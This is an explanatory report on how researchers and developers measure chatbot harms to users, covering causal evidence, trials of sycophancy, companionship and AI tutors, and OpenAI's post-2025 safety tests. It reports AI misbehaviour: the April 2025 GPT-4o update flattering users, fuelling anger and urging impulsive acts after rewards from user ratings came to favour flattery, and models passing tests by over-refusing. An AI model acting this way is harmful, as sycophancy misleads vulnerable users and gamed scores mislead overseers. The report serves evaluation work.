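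Sharma and colleagues studied only conversations on Anthropic's own consumer service, so their sample leaves out conversations with Claude through other companies' products, such as companion apps. They also removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims, on the grounds that Claude should not empower such users. This exclusion makes sense for a study of disempowerment, but it leaves out many harms to other people, such as the target of a stalker.

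The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so a user who asks Claude to settle one small matter in each of 50 conversations might get a mild rating every time, even if she no longer makes any decisions herself. The records usually end when the chat does, so if Claude gives someone bad advice about a debt, they won't show the money he loses months later. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked, and it proposes interviewing users after they receive guidance.

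People who stop using a chatbot leave no further usage records, whatever their reasons. If a chatbot's bad advice makes 1,000 users so unwell or angry that they never return, the measured rate of distress may fall the next month because those users are no longer counted. The developer can see that their accounts are inactive, but not whether they recovered, died or switched to a competitor.

Finally, a rate among users doesn't show whether they are worse off than other people. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so some of its users would show signs of it even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. To judge whether 0.15% is high, researchers would need the rate among people of the same ages in the same countries, measured over the same week with the same definition. Surveys of suicidal planning ask people directly, often about the past year, whereas OpenAI counts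 only what users happen to type. A lower rate among ChatGPT users might mean they are healthier than average, or only that most users planning suicide don't tell ChatGPT.

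## Establishing that the AI system caused the harm

A user may have turned to a chatbot because she was already distressed, the chatbot may have made her distress worse, or both. Another event, such as a divorce, may also explain both her distress and her late-night conversations with the chatbot.

### Distress that would have occurred anyway

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 1,000 are lonely. The lonely adults are four times as likely as the others to use a companion chatbot and four times as likely to be depressed. The chatbot has no effect on anyone.

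| | Users | Depressed users | Non-users | Depressed non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| Not lonely | 900 | 45 (5%) | 8,100 | 405 (5%) |
| Total | 1,300 | 125 (9.6%) | 8,700 | 525 (6.0%) |

Users are about 60% more likely than non-users to be depressed, although the chatbot does nothing. Even a helpful chatbot could look harmful. If it cut depression among lonely users from 20% to 15%, the rate among all users would still be 8.1%, well above the 6.0% among non-users. In general:

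difference between users and non-users = effect of the chatbot on its users + difference that would have existed anyway

A causal claim requires an estimate of how the woman would have fared without the chatbot. Nobody can observe her both with and without it over the same month, so researchers have to base that estimate on other people's results. In this hypothetical town, they could compare lonely users with lonely non-users, and the difference would disappear. In a real town, they can only do this for characteristics they have thought to measure.

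### What each kind of evidence supplies

A *case report* is a detailed account of what happened to one person. It can show how a harm might come about, and sometimes it is enough to establish the cause without a comparison group, as when a man poisons himself with a substance that a chatbot told him to eat and the transcript contains the advice. Case reports are much weaker evidence for common problems with many causes. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened in about 6–8% of participants two to three weeks after a single conversation with a chatbot. The rate was much the same whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby. If a million people had such a conversation, tens of thousands would feel worse soon afterwards,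 and some would reasonably suspect the chatbot.

Surveys reach far more people, but they have the same problem as the invented town. Recent surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, though the direction of the link is unclear (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). Questioning the same people repeatedly helps to establish which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But someone already drifting away from her friends might take up a companion chatbot, so the chatbot may not have caused the loss of contact.

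In a *natural experiment*, something outside the users' control, such as an outage, changes who uses a chatbot or how it behaves. If users' loneliness rises during an outage while non-users' loneliness stays the same, the outage probably caused the rise. However, this shows the effect of losing a chatbot people are used to, which may differ from the effect of starting to use one.

Researchers can also compare how users and similar non-users change over time. If loneliness rises by five points among people who adopt an AI companion and by three points among similar people who don't, the estimated effect is two points. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study of roughly this kind. The study found increases in several forms of adverse psychological and social expression among companion users, although users also described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations.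 The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the companion, which is doubtful if people tend to download one just after a break-up.

A *randomised trial* avoids these problems by assigning participants to groups at random. With enough participants, the groups will be similar on average even in ways that nobody measured, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. A randomised trial is the strongest of these methods for showing that a chatbot has an average effect, but it shows this only for the people in the trial and relative to whatever the other group did.

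People in a randomized trial may differ from the chatbot's usual users. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Participants generally rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. A trial that ignored this preference would average the results of people who want to confide in a chatbot with those of people who never would.

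### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and had daily personal topics (such as what the participant was most grateful for), daily non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

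The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. Participants given personal topics ended up lonelier than those who could choose their own, but less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Participants who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. All these differences were small, with regression coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11 for outcomes on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5.

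Averaged over all nine groups, loneliness fell slightly during the month, and so did contact with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

The most worrying result is that participants who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to nearly 28. The trial did not establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk, although one of the paper's headings states that daily use "impacts loneliness". The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for events during the month. Someone whose partner left in the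 second week might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and feel lonelier by the fourth. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking half the participants to talk for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty.

The same problem affects the comparison between voice and text, even though the researchers assigned those at random. Voice users talked for longer, so the researchers adjusted for time spent, in effect comparing people who used voice for six minutes a day with people who typed for that long. Six minutes was ordinary for the engaging voice but above average for text, so these typists were unusually keen. If keen users tend to be lonelier for other reasons, the adjustment would make voice look better than it is.

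### Trials of companionship, advice and sycophancy

Later trials varied the chatbot's behaviour more directly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers altered the internal calculations of an openly available model, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. They asked each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

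Participants who used friendlier versions reported about six points more sadness on a 100-point scale when each week's conversations ended, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The estimated effect on their emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect over four weeks is unlikely.

About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. Epidemiologists call this figure the *number needed to harm*. The evidence of harm here is weaker than that term suggests, because the pattern is a trend in questionnaire answers and the friendlier versions did not worsen mental health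 on average.

In the same trial, whether emotional conversations appeared harmful depended on the comparison group. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier. The emotional group was no worse off than these people, and the political group was better off. The emotional group may therefore have missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation study.

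In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 2,302 British participants had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, either about their health, career or relationships or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, but wellbeing did not differ between the two groups. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was equally true in the hobby group. The researchers suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

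The strongest trial of sycophancy in 2026 is by Ibrahim and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI Security Institute. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about questionable decisions they had made or were considering, such as ending a friendship.

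The sycophantic group became nearly as willing to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This is a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. The sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, and their mood was no worse. The two groups did not differ significantly on three of the trial's four main outcomes, including how well participants felt other people understood them.

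Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. The researchers measured it in the weekly surveys, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The result therefore shows that sycophancy is worse for satisfaction than neutrality, but it doesn't show whether people would be more satisfied without a chatbot. The neutral chatbot also differed from an ordinary product because the researchers used a second step to remove any validating language.

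In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision and found that sycophantic AI advice brought participants with opposite leanings closer together. A common concern is that such advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. The participants seem to have learned something from the advice while discounting some of the flattery. An evaluator who measured only the flattery would have predicted that they would move further apart.

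Whether a companion chatbot relieves loneliness also depends on what it is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

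### Averages and rare harms

A few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is near zero. If one user in 1,000 got worse by two standard deviations, the average would change by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for any of these trials to detect. A chatbot that severely harms one user in 5,000 would harm 20,000 people among 100 million users, but a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has an 82% chance of including nobody it harms.

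Benefits and harms can also cancel out in a study's average result. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, argues that the same system can intensify a user's existing emotional state, for better or worse. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of Character.AI users, which suggests that companions may reinforce loneliness in people with small social networks. Researchers could test these ideas by recruiting more people with small social networks and deciding in advance to analyse their results separately. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for larger effects among participants with weak social ties and found none, but their sample came from the general population.

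### Trials of AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors show that similar systems can have very different effects. Google tested its Gemini chatbot with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Some of the classes, chosen at random, used Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that test scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. With only 48 classes, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

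Students who started out stronger gained the most. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below would gain about 0.06. Because the teachers planned each lesson, put students in pairs to work with Gemini, and led a discussion afterwards, the result is evidence for the whole arrangement and not for the chatbot alone.

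In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning website Khan Academy, over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen students used the website and its tutor in their remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI. The tutor may have added little because students seldom used it. The median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many of these messages were just answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the tutor well, but that "most students don't use it that way."

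The results from Sierra Leone and Tennessee do not contradict each other, because the trials differed in the kind of student, the teachers' role, the tutor, the outcomes measured, and the comparisons made. The Tennessee trial tested a website and a tutor together, so its estimate of what the AI added rests on earlier results for the website. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* isolates the AI's effect better, because more than 6,000 middle-school students used the same practice software, with AI support randomly assigned. The paper reports that students with AI support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately.

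A company therefore can't use the result from Sierra Leone to show that its own tutor will help students who work alone, and the Tennessee result is not a reason to dismiss the lessons in Sierra Leone. Similarly, a trial in which healthy adults talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day is weak evidence of how one affects a teenager who talks to it all night.

### People at risk, slow harms and replaced models

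The people whom chatbots might harm most are the hardest to study, because no ethics committee should let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot they suspect makes suicide more likely. Luettgau and colleagues limited their trial to a single conversation with members of the general public, partly for ethical and safety reasons. They also screened every reply and replaced those that another model flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Such precautions are right, but they mean the trial tested a safer system than the one the public was using.

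Some trials with people at risk could still be ethical. A developer that has built a more cautious version of its chatbot could give it to half of its users while the rest kept the existing version, so that nobody would get worse treatment than usual. The trial would be acceptable only while the developer was unsure which version was better, and it should stop early if one group did clearly worse.

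Researchers could also encourage some heavy users, chosen at random, to use the chatbot less. If 30% of the encouraged group cut down, compared with 10% of the others, and average loneliness was 0.02 points lower in the encouraged group, then cutting down would have reduced loneliness by an average of 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1 points among those who did so because of the encouragement. This calculation assumes that the encouragement did not affect loneliness in any other way, such as by making people feel guilty, and that it led nobody to use the chatbot more.

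A month-long trial can't detect harms that take years to appear, such as gradually losing touch with friends or never learning to handle an argument. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. The same question applies to possible benefits. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks. Researchers could follow participants for longer, but many in the comparison group would probably start using chatbots, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

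The model may also change before the results arrive. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

Kirk and colleagues partly solved this problem by studying a behaviour that many models share. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for friendliness, using the same scale as for their five experimental versions, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (friendliest). The median model of 2025 scored about 0.28. In the trial, attachment peaked at a friendliness of 0.5. The results can therefore help predict the effects of a model that did not exist during the trial, if friendliness has similar effects in more capable models. That remains uncertain, because the trial used a model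 much smaller than the leading ones.

### Enough evidence for a test

A developer doesn't need proof of harm before writing a test. An unnecessary test mainly wastes some staff time and computing, but many users may be harmed if a necessary one is missing. If a test costs £20,000 and would prevent £2 million of harm from a real problem, it is worth writing whenever the suspected problem has more than a 1% chance of being real. A few credible case reports, or a correlation with a plausible explanation, could easily meet that standard. The developer also has to define the behaviour it suspects, such as agreeing with a user's delusion, to have something to measure.

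A developer needs better evidence before changing the chatbot for everyone, because the change could do harm too. For example, a developer worried about users' attachment might make its chatbot colder. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, about 16% of participants who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions. The developer could use a test to confirm that the new chatbot is colder, but would need a trial to find out whether users are better off.

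Blame requires a different kind of evidence because it concerns a particular person. Suppose 6% of people become depressed over some period without a chatbot and 8% do with it. If the chatbot prevents no cases, it causes 20,000 extra cases per million users, which would more than justify a test. But it causes only two of every eight cases among users, so without other information, the chance that it caused a particular user's depression is 25%. A court that asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused that user's depression would have to answer no. The chance would exceed 50% only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

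Details of an individual case can be strong evidence that an AI system caused harm, even if no trial has found an average effect. For example, a transcript might show that a user who relapsed had been well until a chatbot persuaded her to stop taking her medicine. Blame also depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm and reasonably prevented it. A developer can write a test for the next model without settling whether the system caused the harm or whether the company is to blame.

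## How harms to users became new safety tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The company then explained publicly why its tests had missed the problem. Over the next 18 months it added tests for several kinds of harm to users. Most of these tests were built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

### The flattering update

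OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that the model was flattering users. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

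Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI didn't identify anyone who came to harm, so this was evidence about the model's behaviour rather than its effect on people, but it was enough to justify writing a test.

OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory and data freshness, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked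 beneficial by itself.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether she should leave her job to sell candles. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Which answer scores higher overall depends on how much weight the developer gives to user feedback.

| Weight of user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
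| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose the weight starts at 20% and two teams each propose raising it by ten percentage points. Training would still favour the honest answer with either change alone, but it would favour flattery with both.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company could test it by retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and checking whether the flattery went away.

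### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it. It ran offline tests, which use prepared prompts and no real users, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff chatted with the model to get a feel for it. Safety tests mostly covered malicious users but also included some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Finally, in an A/B test, the company gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users.

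The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some staff who chatted with it said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy internally for a while, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

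The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs up, so a good result on that measure was likely whether or not the answers had improved. Sharma and colleagues later found the same weakness in ratings of Claude, where users rated conversations that could distort their beliefs above average.

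OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers were uneasy. It released the update and later called that "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, since testers might feel uneasy about one update in five and most of those updates might be fine. But instead of either releasing the model or shelving it, OpenAI could have asked the testers what bothered them and spent a few days writing a rough test, such as 200 conversations in which a user describes a bad plan and asks for an opinion.

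### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over faults such as hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B results were good and the only evidence against the model was testers' impressions. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases.

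OpenAI planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and give direct feedback. These volunteers probably like ChatGPT more than most people do, and they may enjoy flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did. Their feedback will be most useful if OpenAI asks them whether the model was right as well as whether they liked it.

The company also said it had learned how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Users can usually catch a sycophantic answer about code by running the code, but they have no such check on advice about a marriage. As use shifts from coding to personal advice, sycophancy that was mostly a nuisance can become dangerous, even if the model hasn't changed.

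### The procedure of October 2025

By October 2025 OpenAI had a five-step procedure for risks to users in sensitive conversations:

1. Define the problem by listing the different types of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it with tests, data from real conversations and research on users.
3. Ask outside experts to review the definitions and policies.
4. Reduce the risk by further training or by changing the product.
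5. Measure again, and repeat the earlier steps if necessary.

For emotional reliance, for example, OpenAI first had to write a guide, which it calls a *taxonomy*, that separates healthy use from harmful attachment and describes good and bad replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that she likes talking to AI more than to real people. The improved model thanks her, explains that it is there to add to what people give her, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

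The taxonomy is used both to train the model and to track its performance, which keeps the two consistent but means that any mistake in it will affect both. If its authors treated every warm reply as a sign of unhealthy attachment, the model would learn to be cold and would score well for it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot, which suggests that this would matter to users. Review by outside experts is one way to catch such a mistake, although clinicians don't always agree on what a good answer is, as a later section describes.

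OpenAI then added two of the new subjects to its baseline tests for all future models: emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The existing tests covered suicide and self-harm. The company started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It believed its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form of depression.

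### Tests built from failures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model. (A *system card* is the report on safety testing that a developer publishes with a model.) Each score is the share of answers that another AI model judged to be within OpenAI's policies. The first two tests were new, so OpenAI ran them on the August version after its release.

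| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, user shows intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, user wants instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so the August version's score of 0.273 does not mean that it answered badly in 73% of conversations about mental health. Testing on such cases is a sensible way to find out whether a model has improved, because nearly every model would get nearly full marks on a test made of typical conversations.

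A test built from an older model's failures can exaggerate how much a newer model has improved. For example, two models that are equally good overall might each fail 500 of the same 10,000 conversations, with only 100 failures in common. If the developer builds a test from the first model's 500 failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 80%. A test built from the second model's failures would reverse the scores. The newer model almost always has this advantage, because the failures have to come from models that already exist.

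OpenAI's new tests may have had some of this bias. On those tests, the share of failing answers fell by 95% for emotional reliance and 90% for mental health. OpenAI estimated that bad answers fell by about 80% for emotional reliance and 65% for mental health in recent real conversations, which it had not selected for the old model's mistakes. The two sets of figures define a bad answer differently, so the comparison is rough. The improvement was probably real but smaller than it appeared on the tests.

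A developer could check whether the October version is better by collecting a fresh set of difficult conversations without looking at how either model answers them. It could also gather new failures from the October version and test the August version on them. If the August version did much worse on those too, the October version's advantage would be clear.

Fixing one fault can also cause another. The October version was slightly less accurate on a set of short factual questions, at 0.44 compared with 0.46. There is no evidence that the work on mental health caused the drop, but a developer that ran only the new tests would have missed it.

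### When a test wears out

A test stops being useful when every model does well on it. OpenAI had already replaced an older set of safety tests for this reason, according to its *GPT-5.6* (2026). The new set, called Production Benchmarks, uses conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. The October 2025 tests were part of Production Benchmarks.

Replacing the conversations keeps a test difficult but makes old and new scores hard to compare. If a model scores 0.97 one year and its successor scores 0.94 the next, the successor may be worse or the new conversations may be harder. OpenAI therefore reruns the current tests on a few earlier models and warns readers not to compare scores across system cards. Even when a test hasn't changed, it has to be run the same way each time for scores to be comparable. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected its new model GPT-6 Astra's scores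 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the test.

Keeping some of the old conversations would help too. A model trained to handle this year's difficult cases may no longer handle those from two years ago well. Software engineers deal with the same problem by keeping a test for every bug they fix and running all the tests before each release.

### Simulated users

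In the older kind of multi-turn test, someone prepares a conversation in advance and the model writes only the last reply. The test can't show whether the model would have made the conversation worse, because the earlier replies aren't its own. A model might agree a little too readily in its second reply and, by its twentieth, be helping the user plan to confront an imaginary enemy.

By August 2026 OpenAI was reporting tests in which another AI plays the user and responds to the model's replies. The company bases these simulations on cases that earlier models handled badly, and the simulated users try to draw out bad replies. The score is the share of all the model's replies, not only the last, that stay within policy. The table compares two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, with its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

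| Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced, with about 10% of its replies breaking the rules, up from about 3%. On the fixed self-harm test in the same system card, the two models had nearly identical scores of 0.934 and 0.937. If OpenAI had relied on the fixed test, it would have missed the decline.

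A per-reply score can also understate the risk to users. If each reply independently had a 3.3% chance of breaking the rules, 49% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one bad reply. With a 9.9% chance, 88% would. Bad replies probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true figures are lower, but a single bad reply may be enough to harm someone at risk of suicide. A developer could publish both the per-reply and per-conversation rates from the same transcripts.

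OpenAI released the model after seeing no increase in bad answers about self-harm in a trial with real users. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed. The trial is reassuring only if it included enough conversations about self-harm, and OpenAI didn't say how many there were.

### Errors that users report

Some tests use failures that users have reported. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and gives each new model the same prompts. Another model with web access checks the new answers for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these prompts than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Luna made about 30% fewer.

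The most direct way to turn complaints into tests is to use the errors that users flag. A user who corrects ChatGPT about a train time, for example, may supply a test question for the next model. But this works only for mistakes that users notice. Users will flag a date they know is wrong, but they may believe a false answer about an illness they know nothing about. The flagged cases will therefore contain too many errors on subjects that users know well and too few on subjects where they most need help.

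Users are even less likely to report flattery. The man with the bad business plan gave his conversation the top rating and would never have flagged it. To find cases like his, a developer has to search ordinary conversations or have experts write examples.

### Choosing a test from ordinary use

For its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic searched ordinary conversations without waiting for a failed release. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where users asked for guidance. The rate was higher for spirituality (38%) than for relationships (25%), but more of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships.

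A developer with time for only one new test has to choose between these topics. If 1,000 conversations are about spirituality and 5,000 are about relationships, then at Anthropic's rates 380 of the spirituality conversations and 1,250 of the relationship conversations would be sycophantic. A fix that halved both rates would prevent 190 sycophantic conversations about spirituality or 625 about relationships. Spirituality would still be the better choice if flattery did more than three times as much harm there, for example by encouraging delusions. The rates don't measure how harmful each case is, since a user who hears that her poem about God is profound and a user who hears that she is God's messenger both count as one case.

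A sycophancy test also needs conversations in which the user is right. Otherwise a model could pass by disagreeing with everyone. Other safety tests similarly need harmless requests, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing to answer. OpenAI checked for this in September 2026 and reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while also refusing fewer harmless ones.

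### From emergencies to everyday problems

The tests of 2025 dealt mainly with people in crisis. Most people who discuss their feelings with a chatbot are not in crisis, and a model that recognises psychosis may still give poor advice to someone who has argued with his sister. OpenAI introduced MentalHealthBench in September 2026, saying that most existing tests had concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the benchmark, which also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting another person.

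DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a short Chinese news item that an AI model wrote, reports that OpenAI's MentalHealthBench has 1,215 invented conversations in 19 languages. The people in them include teenagers, adults and carers. Experts from 22 countries wrote 5,262 weighted criteria, about four per conversation.

Scoring an answer against weighted criteria is more exact than judging only whether it broke the rules. If a woman asks for help because she is worried about her brother's drinking, an answer might earn five points for asking whether he is in immediate danger and two for suggesting how to raise it with him. An answer that did only the second would get two points out of seven, even though nothing in it was unsafe.

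A long answer can earn points just by mentioning more things. On HealthBench, whose criteria work similarly, OpenAI deducts about three points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. A test of mental health conversations needs such a correction at least as much, because a frightened person may not read a long list of suggestions.

Because the conversations are invented, OpenAI could publish MentalHealthBench for anyone to use. It could hardly publish real conversations with people in distress, so outsiders can't inspect the cases in its Production Benchmarks. But future models may be trained on the published conversations, which would raise their scores without necessarily making them better with new users. A developer therefore has reason to keep both kinds of test.

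Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the 7 October update, included MentalHealthBench along with tests involving simulated users, errors flagged by users, and users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from early September, included all of these except MentalHealthBench, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 26 October, included all four. These tests had become a routine part of a release, whereas no test for sycophancy was routine in April 2025.

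### Tests for teenagers

In August 2026, OpenAI published its first separate tests for users under 18. The company applies stricter rules to teenagers on matters such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance. For example, the model should not role-play romance with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The tests include some of the most difficult examples from real use.

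GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm and 0.971 on sexual content, but only 0.808 on eating disorders, which was still well above the previous model's 0.635. Yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the models. By the usual calculation, a gap of 17 percentage points would be significant if each model had been tested on more than about 50 separate conversations. Either the test was very small or the remark was not meant to cover eating disorders. If the test was that small, a serious decline in a later model could also go undetected.

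On emotional reliance, the score for teenagers went from 0.937 to 0.921. A change of that size could easily be chance.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for accounts that it knows or believes belong to teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American children's media organisation Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT from outside the company in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. In its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought a referral was necessary, but it continued to refuse explicit sexual role-play.

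The institute also found faults that a test of the model alone could not reveal. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content on the model without the product's additional safeguards. These tests are useful for learning how the model behaves when those safeguards fail, but they don't check whether parents receive alerts.

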